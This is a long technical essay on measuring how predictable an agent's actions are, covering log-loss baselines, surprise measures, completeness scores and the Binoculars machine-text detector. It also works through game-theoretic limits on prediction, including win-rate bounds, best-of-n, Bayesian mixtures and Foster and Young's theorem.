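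Information can also leak through the prompt. In a further test, Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current round's reward from the information that the software retrieved for two of the models. The loss rose to 0.669 nats for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, almost the 0.693 of a coin toss. They conclude that the original fit depended heavily on the task-specific information supplied. The problem seems more serious than that. A player choosing an alien doesn't yet know whether it will hand over treasure, so a predictor that sees the reward has information the player lacked. Nearly all of the two models' advantage over a coin toss disappeared when the reward was removed, so the original losses of 0.54 and 0.55 are poor evidence of how well the models could have forecast the choices in advance.

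## Setting the baseline

Llama 4 Maverick's loss was 0.54 nats per decision in the two-step task, where giving both options equal probability would score 0.69. In chess, with about thirty legal moves per turn, the same loss would be remarkably low. A loss therefore means little without a baseline, and the choice of baseline determines what the result measures.

### Rare hands and surprising hands

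Every bridge hand is extremely improbable. Science News Letter's *Thirteen Spades* (1935) gives the chance of receiving all the spades as one in 635,013,559,600, and the same odds apply to any other specific hand. Each hand therefore has a surprisal of 39.2 bits, yet players routinely pick up their cards without feeling surprised.

The mathematician Warren Weaver separated rarity from surprise in 1948. Williamson, Almond and Mislevy (2013), in *Model Criticism of Bayesian Networks with Latent Variables*, explain that he counted an event as surprising only if its probability is small compared with those of the other possible outcomes. His surprise index is

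$$W(a)=\frac{\sum_b q(b)^2}{q(a)}.$$

The numerator is the average probability the forecast gives to outcomes drawn from the forecast itself. Cook (2024) points out in *A surprising result about surprise index* that if all outcomes are equally likely, each has an index of 1, however many there are, so every bridge hand scores 1. Cook contrasts this with the number of legs a randomly selected person has, where two scores about 1 and any other number scores very high.

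The matching correction for surprisal is the one that the commenter on *Expected Creative Surprises* suggested, which subtracts the forecast's own entropy. For a bridge hand this gives 39.2 − 39.2 = 0 bits. *Mutual Information Surprise* describes a different correction, which subtracts the smallest surprisal that any outcome could have had. In the four-move example, the forecast was 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, with an entropy of 1.75 bits, and the measures are:

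| Move | Surprisal (bits) | Minus the forecast's entropy | Minus the smallest surprisal | Weaver's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.38 |
| C | 3 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.75 |
| D | 3 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.75 |

The entropy correction averages 0.875 bits for this agent, which suggests that the predictor is overconfident. The correction doesn't measure how hard the agent is to predict, because a forecast that gives every option an equal chance always scores zero.

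These corrections also don't explain why a player dealt thirteen spades would suspect the shuffle, since they score that bridge hand zero like any other. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2019) argue in *Seeing Patterns in Randomness* that people are surprised when they see a pattern where their model implies only noise. They mention the Bulgarian national lottery, which drew the same six numbers twice in a row in 2009. Officials insisted that manipulation was impossible, but a commission investigated.

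Their measure compares the length of an outcome's code under the assumed probabilities with the length of its shortest description. A hand of cards that can be described as "all the spades" has a much shorter description than most hands. In effect, they compare the forecast with a second forecast that gives simple patterns more probability. A baseline for an agent's actions is likewise a second forecast of the same events.

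### Five references for one player

Let $L$ be the predictor's average loss and $L_b$ the loss of a baseline forecast $b$ on the same actions. The number of bits the predictor saves per action is

$$L_b-L=\mathbb E\left[\log_2\frac{q(a)}{b(a)}\right].$$

The agent's own entropy cancels out. The table gives invented figures for a chess player and a predictor whose loss is 2 bits per move.

| Baseline | Its loss (bits) | Bits saved | What the saving measures |
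|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances for every legal move | 5.0 | 3.0 | Everything the predictor knows beyond the rules |
| The player's overall move frequencies | 4.2 | 2.2 | Knowledge beyond the player's favourite moves |
| The same kind of model, with the position hidden | 4.3 | 2.3 | What the position is worth to that kind of model |
| A model of typical players | 2.4 | 0.4 | Knowledge of this player in particular |
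| The best predictor known | 1.8 | −0.2 | How far the predictor lags behind the best |

The equal-chances baseline needs no data, but it is easy to compute wrongly. Its loss is the average of the logarithm of the number of legal moves, not the logarithm of the average number. Suppose half the positions have 2 legal moves and half have 32. The logarithms are 1 and 5 bits, so the baseline loss is 3 bits. The average number of moves is 17, which has a logarithm of 4.09 bits. The second calculation never gives a lower figure than the first, so it can make the predictor look better than it is. In this example, a predictor with a loss of 2 bits removes 33% of the correct baseline loss but appears to remove 51%.

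This baseline also rewards a predictor for ruling out actions that nobody would consider. If an agent has four sensible options, adding 28 absurd ones to the list raises the baseline loss from 2 bits to 5. A predictor with a loss of 1.5 bits then removes 70% of the baseline loss instead of 25%, but the whole increase comes from ruling out the absurd options.

Predicting from the agent's overall action frequencies is a stricter baseline than giving every action equal probability. Suppose a software agent reads a file in 80% of its steps, edits one in 15% and deletes one in 5%. The equal-probability baseline has a loss of 1.58 bits per step, and the frequency baseline has a loss of 0.88. A predictor with a loss of 0.8 bits improves on the first by half but on the second by less than a tenth. Most of its improvement over equal probabilities comes from predicting that the agent usually reads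 files.

In chess, the frequencies need rescaling over the legal moves in each position, since a player's favourite move is often illegal. They should also come from games outside the test set. Counting them on the test games makes the baseline slightly too good, because it is then fitted to the same moves it is tested on.

### Hiding the situation

Xu and colleagues' V-information uses the third baseline in the table. To hide the situation $x$, they replace it with a null input $\varnothing$, a blank that contains no information about the action:

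$$I_{\mathcal V}(x\to a)=H_{\mathcal V}(a\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(a\mid x).$$

If the available actions are always the same and the class can express any fixed forecast, the best forecast given the blank is the overall frequencies, so the second and third baselines are the same. A more limited class may do worse than the frequencies, as in the table.

Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024), in *Data Checklist*, estimate V-information by training one copy of a language model with the input and another without it, then subtracting their losses on fresh examples. They applied this to a collection of sentence pairs known as SNLI, in which the answer says whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither. The full input was worth 0.969 bits. The words that occurred in both sentences were worth 0.289 bits on their own, almost 30% of the total, although the other words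 are the ones that should settle the answer. (These figures are averages over the tokens of each answer, so they don't show how much of the 1.585 bits in a choice between three equally common answers the model removed.)

The same method can show what a predictor of an agent relies on, much as Da Pelo and colleagues did by testing without the current round's reward.

The difference between a baseline's loss and a predictor's loss can misstate what a source of information adds to the baseline if the predictor doesn't also see what the baseline sees. Suppose a software agent applies one of two tools to one of four files, and all eight combinations are equally common, so the agent's choice has an entropy of 3 bits. The user's request determines the tool, and the folder listing determines the file. A predictor that sees only the request has a loss of 2 bits, and a baseline that sees only the listing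 has a loss of 1 bit, so subtraction gives the request a value of −1 bit. But a predictor that sees both has a loss of 0 bits, so the request adds 1 bit to what the listing already provides.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Conditional probing*, a study of what the layers of a language model encode. Their method trains one predictor on the baseline's information and another on that information plus the new source, then subtracts the two losses. When the second predictor had only a layer of the language model ELMo, subtraction gave the first contextual layer 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech and the second layer 0.16. When it also had the baseline's information, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent gap between the layers had come from information the baseline already contained.

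### Typical players and better predictors

Comparing the predictor with a model of a comparison population shows how much of the predictor's success comes from knowing this agent rather than agents like it. In the table, a model of typical players has a cross-entropy of 2.4 bits on the player's moves, and knowledge of the individual lowers this by only 0.4 bits. The two models should have the same design and a similar amount of training, or the gap may only show that one is the better network. A network with a rating setting, such as Maia-2, avoids part of this problem because the same network can forecast typical players at different ratings.

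An experimenter can also keep the predictor fixed and compare its loss on the agent with its loss on a population of other agents. Cao and colleagues did this in their human-likeness scale, with people as the population. An agent can score above the human average on such a scale if it is easier to predict than people are.

If the baseline is the best predictor known, it changes whenever someone trains a better one. A predictor's deficit of 0.2 bits today may be 0.5 next year, even if neither the agent nor the predictor has changed. The advantage of this baseline is that the deficit is a definite lower limit on how much the predictor could still improve.

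### Shares of the loss

Researchers often turn the saving into a share of the baseline loss:

$$R^2=1-\frac{L}{L_b}=\frac{L_b-L}{L_b}.$$

With overall frequencies as the baseline, this share is the pseudo-R-squared that the economist Daniel McFadden introduced for models of choice. It resembles the ordinary R-squared, the share of variance that a regression explains. Xu and colleagues show that the ordinary R-squared is V-information in another form when the forecasts are bell curves with a fixed spread. A reported share is incomplete without the name of its baseline, because the share changes with the baseline. In the chess example, the predictor's share is 60% against equal chances, 52% against the overall frequencies, 17% against typical players and −11% against the best predictor.

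The share of the baseline loss that a predictor removes is best computed from total losses. Suppose the baseline losses in two positions are 5 bits and 0.1 bits, and the predictor's losses are 2 and 0.2. The predictor removes 2.9 of the 5.1 bits in total, or 57%. Averaging the separate shares, 60% and −100%, gives −20%, which is a much less fair description of the predictor. In a position with one legal move, the separate share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

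A low share can mean that the predictor is poor or that the agent is random. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, give the example of 55% accuracy, which would be strikingly good for forecasting whether a stock will rise and extremely weak for forecasting the movement of the Earth. Their measure, completeness, divides by the removable part of the loss only:

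$$\kappa=\frac{L_b-L}{L_b-L^*},$$

where $L^*$ is the floor, the lowest expected loss that any rule could reach from the same information. Under log-loss, the floor is the agent's own entropy. (A researcher interested in one kind of predictor could use the V-entropy of its class instead.)

If the baseline loss is 5 bits per move and the model's loss is 2, the model removes 60% of the baseline loss. Completeness is also 60% if the floor is zero, as it is for a deterministic chess engine. If the floor is 1.5 bits, completeness is (5 − 2)/(5 − 1.5), or 86%, and only 0.5 bits of the model's 2-bit loss come from its own errors.

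Fudenberg and colleagues estimated the floor with a method they call Table Lookup. For each distinct situation, it finds the best forecast from the training data, with no theory connecting one situation to another. They then scored it on data left out of the training, as they did the models. They applied the measure to three areas of human behavior:

- For the sums of money that people consider equivalent to a lottery ticket, Cumulative Prospect Theory was 95% complete. This standard model of risky choice had a mean squared error of 67.38, which seems poor until one learns that almost none of it was removable.
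- For sequences that people make up to resemble random ones, the best model was only 24% complete.
- For people's first moves in unfamiliar games, the completeness of a given model depended on which games the researchers included.

The first result suggests that better forecasts of how people value lotteries need new information about the people or the lotteries, while the second suggests that a better model could do more with the existing information. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports that several later studies found economic models to be nearly complete on their data. A nearly complete model can still predict people poorly, because the measure ignores the loss at the floor.

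Completeness can fall without any change in the model's forecasts. If the experimenter adds the player's previous games to the recorded situation and this lowers the floor from 1.5 bits to 1, the completeness of a model that doesn't use those games falls from 86% to 75%.

A high completeness score also doesn't show that a model contains much insight, because a flexible enough model can fit almost any behavior. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore reports completeness together with restrictiveness, which is high for models that fit made-up data badly. Restrictiveness matters to economists because they want a theory that rules things out, but someone who only wants to know how predictable an agent is can use as flexible a predictor as they like, provided they test it on fresh data.

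### When the floor is uncertain

Table Lookup needs many observations of each situation. Chess positions seldom repeat after the opening, so a table would have almost no data on later positions. Its loss on new games would be high, and a floor that is too high makes every model look more complete than it is. Scoring the table on the same games that filled it would set the floor too low and make models look less complete than they are. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that both the fitted model and the floor need to be tested on held-out data.

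The usual substitute for the floor is the loss of the best predictor known. That loss is at least as high as the true floor, so using it can overstate completeness but can't understate it. Suppose equal chances would give a loss of 5 bits on the masters' moves that Tang and colleagues scored. Maia 1900 was the best of the older networks, with a loss of 2.28 bits. That loss would have served as the floor, making Maia 1900 100% complete by definition. Using Maia-2's loss of 2.01 bits as the floor instead lowers Maia 1900's completeness to 91%.

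When the baseline and the floor are close together, a small error in the estimated floor changes completeness a lot. For example, if a person imitates coin tosses fairly well, the baseline loss might be 1 bit, the floor 0.95, and a model's loss 0.98. The model has removed 0.02 of the 0.05 removable bits, so its completeness is 40%. Overestimating the floor by 0.02 bits would raise this to 67%, and underestimating it by the same amount would lower it to 29%. In the chess example, where the floor is 1.5 bits, an error of that size changes completeness by about half a percentage point.

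The original four-move forecast shows how extreme the figures can get. Its loss was 2.625 bits, compared with 2 bits for the equal-chances baseline and 1.75 bits for the agent's own entropy. The share of the baseline removed is −31%, and completeness is −250%. Completeness is so much lower because it divides the same 0.625-bit deficit by the 0.25-bit gap between the baseline and the entropy, rather than by the full 2-bit baseline.

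Researchers should therefore report the three losses (the baseline, the model's loss and the floor) next to any completeness figure. A confidence interval is also useful, and researchers can bootstrap one by recomputing all three losses for every resampled set of games. If the interval is as wide as 20% to 90%, it is better to report only the saving in bits.

### Binoculars

The baseline problem affects detectors of machine-written text. Text from a language model tends to have a low log-loss under other language models, so a low loss suggests that a machine wrote the text. But the loss also depends on the prompt, which the detector usually can't see. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. "Capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely appear together, so the loss is high without the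 prompt, and a detector that used only the loss would have attributed the text to a person.

Their detector, Binoculars, divides the loss on the text by the loss to be expected if a second language model had chosen each next token. In the main experiments, the predictor was Falcon-7B-Instruct, with forecast $q$, and the second model was its close relative Falcon-7B, with forecast $r$. For a text with tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots$,

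$$B=\frac{-\sum_t\ln q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{-\sum_t\sum_v r(v\mid x_{<t})\ln q(v\mid x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $v$ runs over every possible token. The baseline is a comparison population with one member, and it faces the same situations as the real writer. (The paper's general formula puts the second model in the numerator, but its stated settings match the version above, as does the description of the code in *CrisisFake* (2026).)

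The capybara text had a log-perplexity of 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine texts. Its Binoculars score was 0.73, which implies an expected loss of about 3.0. The detector classifies texts scoring below 0.901 as machine-written, so it classified this one correctly.

A score below 1 means the text was less surprising than Falcon-7B's own choices would have been. One likely reason for such scores is that chat models write less randomly than sampling directly from Falcon-7B's probabilities would. If so, the score partly measures the writer's own entropy, the same complication Cao and colleagues found in their human-likeness scores. Running a chat model at a higher temperature should then make the detector more likely to classify its text as human.

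In their own tests, Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars caught over 90% of the samples from ChatGPT and other models while wrongly flagging 0.01% of human texts. They chose such a strict limit because false accusations do the most harm, and they cite earlier work in which commercial detectors flagged 48–76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. They stress that the score indicates only whether a similar language model could have produced the text, which matters for passages that models have memorised.

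Dividing by the baseline makes the score unstable when the baseline is small, as with completeness. After "1, 2, 3,", almost any writer continues with "4, 5, 6". If the expected loss is 0.02 nats per token and the actual loss is 0.03, the score is 1.5, which suggests a human author based on a difference of only 0.01 nats per token.

Later evaluations have used Binoculars as a standard for comparing detectors, but not always with the same baseline. *SPADE* (2026) runs it with three pairs of models, from the Falcon, LLaMA and Qwen families. *VietBinoculars* (2025) adapts the method to Vietnamese. Changing either model changes the score of every text, so a cut-off of 0.901 for one pair has no special meaning for another. *CrisisFake*, which tests detectors on social media posts about disasters, found that the Binoculars code averages the expected loss over slightly more positions than the actual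 loss. In a post of twenty tokens, one extra position makes up about 5% of the average.

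## How much a stronger agent must surprise a predictor

Arbital's argument about Deep Blue rules out only exact prediction, but the same reasoning applies to approximate prediction. The more closely a predictor's forecasts match the agent's policy, the better the predictor could play by following them. A predictor who plays much worse than the agent must therefore have some minimum excess loss.

### Playing from the forecasts

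Suppose the predictor plays chess by sampling each move from its own forecast of the agent's move, as RandomBlue does with forecasts for Deep Blue. Suppose also that the agent wins 90% of its games, while the predictor, playing this way, wins 50% against the same opponents.

Each of the two players produces a probability distribution over complete games. The opponents' probabilities cancel, as the environment's do when two agents face the same tasks, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is the predictor's excess loss per game. By the data-processing inequality, merging all possible games into "won" and "not won" can't raise this divergence. If the agent wins a share $u$ of its games and the imitation wins a share $v$, then

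$$\text{excess loss per game}\;\ge\;u\log_2\frac{u}{v}+(1-u)\log_2\frac{1-u}{1-v}.$$

With $u=0.9$ and $v=0.5$, the right side is 0.9 × 0.848 − 0.1 × 2.322, or 0.53 bits. If the agent makes forty moves per game, the minimum excess loss is about 0.013 bits per move. When the excess loss is zero, the two win rates must be equal, which is the original argument.

The predictor's own win rate can replace the imitation's win rate, $v$, if the predictor already plays as well as it can. The imitation then can't win more often than the predictor, because otherwise the predictor could win more often by playing from its forecasts. The minimum rises as $v$ falls, so this substitution may understate the minimum but never overstates it.

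The formula also gives an upper limit on the agent's win rate from the predictor's excess loss. If the excess loss is only 0.001 bits per move, or 0.04 bits per game, and the predictor's imitation of the agent wins half its games, then the agent wins at most 62% of its own.

| Agent wins | Imitation wins | Minimum per game (bits) | Minimum per move, forty moves (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.03 | 0.0007 |
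| 90% | 50% | 0.53 | 0.013 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.92 | 0.023 |
| 90% | 10% | 2.54 | 0.063 |
| 99% | 1% | 6.50 | 0.162 |

If the imitation wins half its games, the minimum can't exceed 1 bit per game, however strong the agent is. In general, if the imitation wins a fraction $v$ of its games, the minimum can't exceed $\log_2(1/v)$ bits per game, so it can be large only against opponents the imitation almost never beats.

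The minimum therefore depends on the opponents, even when the agent and the predictor stay the same. Ignoring draws, win rates of 90% and 50% put the agent 382 Elo points above the imitation. Against opponents as strong as the agent, the agent would win 50% of games and the imitation 10%, which gives a minimum of 0.74 bits per game. The highest minimum for this gap in strength is 0.82 bits per game, against opponents that the agent beats 67% of the time and the imitation beats 18% of the time. Each minimum applies to the positions the agent reaches against those opponents.

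The formula applies only if the opponents treat the two players the same except in response to their moves. If they play timidly because they know they are facing Deep Blue, part of its higher win rate comes from its reputation.

### 0.013 bits and 0.58 bits

In chess, Maia 1100's excess loss on masters' moves was at least 0.58 bits per move, apart from sampling error, or about 44 times the 0.013 bits in the example.

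Part of the discrepancy comes from the example's smaller gap in strength. If an imitation that sampled its moves from Maia 1100's forecasts played at a rating of 1100, and the masters played at 2000, the gap would be 900 points. Against the opponents that make the bound highest for that gap, the bound would be 3.7 bits per game, or 0.09 bits per move. The measured figure is still six times as large.

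The bound is low because it counts only differences that show up in the result. Suppose one critical move decides each game, the agent finds it 90% of the time and the imitation 50%, and the forecast matches the agent's policy exactly on the other thirty-nine moves. The excess loss is then 0.53 bits on the critical move and zero on the rest, which is exactly the minimum for an agent this much stronger.

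Now suppose that in ten other positions per game, the agent has two equally good moves and always plays the same one, while the forecast gives each 50%. This adds 10 bits per game to the excess loss without changing the result of any game.

The comparison therefore shows that a gap in strength doesn't by itself require an excess loss as large as Maia 1100's. The rest of the excess loss may still come from better moves rather than harmless habits, because a master may choose a slightly better move in most positions, and each of those choices adds to the loss even if only a few decide games. The comparison also doesn't test the bound, because that would require knowing how often an imitation that sampled its moves from Maia 1100's forecasts would beat the masters' opponents.

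The bound also applies only to the excess loss, and the predictor's total loss can be lower for a stronger agent. Suppose the predictor gives the critical move a 70% probability. If a player finds it 70% of the time, the loss is 0.88 bits, all from the player's own entropy. If a stronger player finds it 99% of the time, the excess loss is 0.45 bits and the player's own entropy is 0.08 bits, for a total of 0.53. The stronger player is less surprising because the predictor already gave the best move the highest probability. The bound therefore doesn't establish that an observer grows less sure of the next move as the agent gets smarter. That claim also requires the assumption that the agent often plays moves to which the predictor assigns a low probability.

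### The best of ten draws

The win-rate bound gives a minimum. There is also a maximum for agents that are stronger only because they choose better among the same ideas. Suppose an agent draws $n$ actions independently from the predictor's forecast, ranks them, and takes the best. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that the KL divergence, which here is the predictor's excess loss, is at most

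$$\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}\ \text{nats}.$$

This is 0.28 bits for two draws, 2.0 bits for ten, 5.2 bits for a hundred and 18.5 bits for a million.

Beirami and colleagues study this procedure, known as best-of-n, as a way to improve a language model's answers. Their proof assumes a finite number of possible answers and a ranking without ties. A short argument shows where the formula comes from. Arrange the possible actions from worst to best along a line from 0 to 1, and give each a stretch as long as its forecast probability. Drawing an action from the forecast is the same as picking a random point on the line and reading off the action there. The best of $n$ draws is the action under the rightmost of $n$ random points. That point has the density $nu^{n-1}$ at position $u$, so its divergence from a single random point is

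$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\!\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Reading off the action merges all the points in a stretch, and merging can't raise the divergence.

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula, which earlier papers had treated as exact, can overestimate the excess loss. In their example, there are two equally likely answers, one better than the other. An agent that takes the best of ten draws gives the better answer 1,023 times in 1,024. The formula gives an excess loss of 2.0 bits, but the actual excess loss is 0.99 bits and stays below 1 bit however many draws the agent makes.

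The formula is nearly exact when every action is improbable. If no action has a forecast probability above $\delta$, the formula is too high by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$ nats. For ten long written answers, each with a probability of at most one in a million, the error is no more than 0.0002 nats. The formula can be far too high for chess, where moves often have probabilities of 20% or 40%. As $n$ grows, the agent almost always finds the best action, and the excess loss approaches that action's surprisal. If the forecast gives the best move a probability of 25%, the limit is 2 bits.

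The limit on excess loss also depends on how much of the output each draw covers. An agent that takes the best of ten draws at each of forty moves can have an excess loss of up to 81 bits per game. For an agent that draws ten complete written answers and submits the best, the limit is 2.0 bits for the whole answer.

Taking the best of three can produce an excess of at most 0.62 bits, slightly more than the 0.58 bits for Maia 1100 on masters' moves. A player who thought of three moves that an 1100-rated player might make, and chose well among them, could produce an excess of about that size. This doesn't show that masters choose their moves this way. The limit is the same for an agent that takes the worst of three, so we can't tell from the amount of surprise whether an agent is picking better moves or worse ones.

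Choosing the best of several draws can improve an agent's actions with close to the least possible surprise. When ties are rare, the best of nine draws beats a single fresh draw 90% of the time and produces 1.89 bits of surprise. Any method that wins 90% of the time must produce at least 1.88 bits. An agent could instead keep drawing until it found an action in the top fifth of the forecast. By Beirami and colleagues' formulas, this also wins 90% of the time and takes only five draws on average, but it produces 2.32 bits of surprise.

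The maximum doesn't apply to an agent that finds candidate moves without drawing them from the forecast. If an engine plays a move with a forecast probability of one in a million, the surprisal is 19.9 bits. An agent that drew a hundred moves from the forecast would have about one chance in 10,000 of drawing that move.

### Learning from a list of candidates

The predictors so far have had fixed forecasts, but a predictor that learns can do much better over a long record. Suppose it starts with a list of candidate policies and gives them weights that add up to 1. Its forecast is the weighted average of the candidates' forecasts. After each action, it multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This update is Bayes' rule, and the forecast is called a Bayesian mixture.

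Suppose the agent's true policy $p$ is on the list with a starting weight of $w$. The mixture's probability for a whole record of $T$ actions is the weighted sum of the candidates' probabilities for it, so it can't be less than the true policy's term in the sum:

$$\xi(a_1,\dots,a_T)=\sum_k w_k\,p_k(a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\ge\;w\,p(a_1,\dots,a_T).$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

$$-\log_2\xi(a_1,\dots,a_T)\;\le\;-\log_2 p(a_1,\dots,a_T)+\log_2\frac1w.$$

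The predictor's total surprisal therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the policy all along by at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits. With 1,024 equally weighted candidates, the excess is at most 10 bits however long the record is, which over 10,000 actions is at most 0.001 bits per action. This bound holds for every possible record, not only on average.

Suppose a predictor starts with 1,024 equally likely deterministic policies, one of which is the agent's. If half of them predict left and half predict right, the agent's choice has a surprisal of 1 bit and eliminates half of the list. After ten such choices, only the agent's policy remains, and the predictor makes no more errors. If instead 1,023 policies predict left and the agent goes right, that single choice has a surprisal of 10 bits and identifies the agent's policy. Each bit of surprisal corresponds to halving the list, so the total is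 10 bits in both cases.

Together with the win-rate bound, this bound limits how long the gap in strength can last. The win-rate bound requires at least 0.53 bits per game while the agent wins 90% and the imitation 50%, so ten bits are enough for at most 18 such games. After that the imitation has to win more often, because a predictor that has learned the agent's policy can play like the agent. For Deep Blue, the predictor would need to run a program at least as demanding as Deep Blue, so the programmers couldn't have used this method in their heads.

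The guarantee can also be too weak to help. A common choice gives a program of $K$ bits a weight of $2^{-K}$, which makes the extra loss at most $K$ bits. Suppose a chess engine's program is 8 million bits long, and a forecast of equal chances loses 5 bits per move. The extra loss that the guarantee allows is then larger than the entire loss from forecasting equal chances until the record has 1.6 million moves.

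If the true policy isn't on the list, the same inequality holds with any candidate in place of $p$, so the mixture's total loss is at most $\log_2(1/w)$ bits more than that of a candidate with starting weight $w$. But if even the best candidate has an excess loss of 0.3 bits per move, the predictor's excess loss can stay near that rate forever.

### An agent that reads the forecast

An agent can make learning useless by computing the predictor's forecast and taking the action with the lowest probability. Suppose it has $m$ actions and breaks ties by a fixed rule. The smallest of $m$ probabilities that add up to 1 is at most $1/m$, so the surprisal is at least $\log_2 m$ bits every time. This is at least 1 bit with two actions and at least 5.1 bits with 35 legal chess moves. The agent is deterministic, so the whole loss is excess. The predictor's best response is to give every action the same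 probability, which keeps the loss at exactly $\log_2 m$.

The mixture bound still holds, and it implies that such an agent can't be on the predictor's list. If the agent were one of 1,024 equally weighted candidates and had two actions, the predictor's total loss could not exceed 10 bits, but it would reach at least 11 bits after eleven actions. The agent runs the predictor's calculation and then adds a step, so a predictor that tried to include the agent would have to simulate the agent simulating the predictor.

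Secret randomness doesn't help the predictor. If it chooses its forecast by rolling dice that the agent can't see, the agent can still average the possible forecasts and take the action with the lowest average probability. The expected surprisal is at least the surprisal under the average forecast, so it is again at least $\log_2 m$. To do better, the predictor needs information that the agent lacks, or enough extra computing power that the agent can't work out the forecast in time. The defiant agent shows what is possible in principle. An ordinary chess engine doesn't compute a spectator's forecast, so this example gives no reason to expect the same loss on Deep Blue.

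In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) uses a defiant sequence to show how complex a good predictor has to be. His predictors guess the next symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes, however much time, memory or data it needs. The complexity of a sequence is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates it.

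For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence on which every prediction is wrong by running the predictor and writing down the opposite symbol each time. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, so a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity of at least about $n$. If it were much simpler, the sequence generated this way would have complexity below $n$, and the predictor would fail to learn it.

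Legg also shows that about $n$ bits are enough. The predictor runs all programs of up to $n$ bits side by side and uses one whose output matches the record so far. Some of the programs get stuck and never produce the next symbol, and no general method can identify them. The predictor therefore needs a stored count of the programs that keep producing symbols forever, to determine when to stop waiting for the rest. Storing that count takes up to about $n$ bits.

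Some complex agents are still easy to predict. For example, a predictor that always guesses zero eventually learns any sequence that starts with a million random digits and then continues with zeros forever. A predictor does need to be complex to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity.

They also depend on sequences that take a very long time to compute. If a program produces the first $n$ symbols of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps for all large enough $n$, one simple predictor can learn the sequence. An agent that acts within a reasonable time easily meets this condition. But this predictor has to run every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps, which is about $10^{30}$ steps per program by the hundredth action. For real agents, the obstacle is computing time more than program length. Legg notes that his argument also applies to complexity measures that count computing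 time, as long as reversing one symbol takes little computation. A predictor that can learn every agent limited to a given amount of computation then needs roughly that much computation itself, which is close to what the programmers lacked against Deep Blue.

### Too many candidates

To escape the defiant agent, a predictor could in theory use a mixture over every computable policy, but no program can compute that mixture's forecasts exactly. Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, constructs a universal predictor that is optimal for every infinite binary sequence, under a weak definition of computing a forecast. Under this definition, a program produces better and better lower limits on each probability, but no measure of how close they are. No universal predictor exists under the stronger definition, in which a program computes the probabilities to any desired accuracy, because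 the defiant agent could compute them too and take the least likely action.

*Universal Individual-Sequence Prediction with a Primitive-Recursive Superpredictor* (2026) concludes that a computable predictor requires restricting the list for mathematical reasons, apart from any practical ones. But the restriction can go too far. The sequence of all binary words written one after another looks as complex as possible to a predictor with a fixed, finite memory, although a very short program generates it. The paper therefore looks for classes between such finite-state rules and unrestricted programs.

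### Matching pennies for ice cream

The defiant agent tries to falsify the forecast, but Foster and Young (2001) show in *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* that prediction can fail even when players only pursue their own interests. In their example, two people play matching pennies once a day. Each shows heads or tails, and A wins if the coins match and B wins if they don't. If the prize is always a dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose heads with probability 1/2. Each can then forecast the other's policy correctly, and the loss of 1 bit per round comes entirely from the other player's own entropy.

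The prize now depends on which sides the players choose. A gets an ice cream cone for two heads and a milkshake for two tails. If the coins differ, B gets a coke or a bag of chips, depending on which player chose heads. Neither player knows how much the other likes each prize. If A predicts that B will play tails, A plays tails for certain. If B is also a good predictor, B foresees this and plays heads, so A's forecast is wrong. For both forecasts to be right, at least one player must be choosing at random.

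A rational player chooses at random only if the two options have exactly equal expected value. In Foster and Young's example, B predicts that A will play heads with probability 0.127. B is then indifferent only if the values B places on the prizes satisfy one exact equation. At any point, the record of play allows only a finite number of forecasts, and B's values come from a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

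This argument, which goes back to a 1993 paper by Jordan, covers players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extend it to players who plan ahead and may use any learning rule based on the observed actions. Their theorem applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium gives every action some probability. Before play begins, each payoff gets a small random change that only the player who receives that payoff can see. With probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other.

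"Learning to predict" here means that the average squared distance between the forecast and the opponent's policy goes to zero. The excess loss in nats is always at least half that squared distance, so if a player doesn't learn to predict, their average excess loss doesn't go to zero either. The theorem doesn't show how large this loss remains. It supports the published abstract's claim that bad forecasts occur a positive fraction of the time, but not the stronger claim in the abstract of an author's manuscript that they occur in "almost every time period".

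The theorem is about forecasts made by the players themselves. An observer may find that heads comes up with a stable frequency, even though neither player randomizes on any day. An observer who knew both players' tastes and learning rules could predict every move. The players can't, because each has to act on a forecast and the other can see that action.

### A grain of truth

If two players learn by Bayes' rule and each gives the other's true policy some positive weight, the mixture bound implies that their total expected excess loss is finite, so they learn to predict each other. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players learn to predict, and called the condition a grain of truth. Foster and Young's theorem therefore implies that in their games at least one player almost certainly gives the other's true policy zero weight.

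Two players with reasonable beliefs can easily each behave in a way the other considers impossible. Suppose each player in matching pennies thinks the other shows heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each then works out which side is better and plays it for certain, instead of choosing at random with a fixed probability as the other expects. Adding more candidate policies doesn't necessarily help, because a player who considers more possibilities also behaves in more complicated ways. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large set of policies that also contains the best responses of players who learn from that set.

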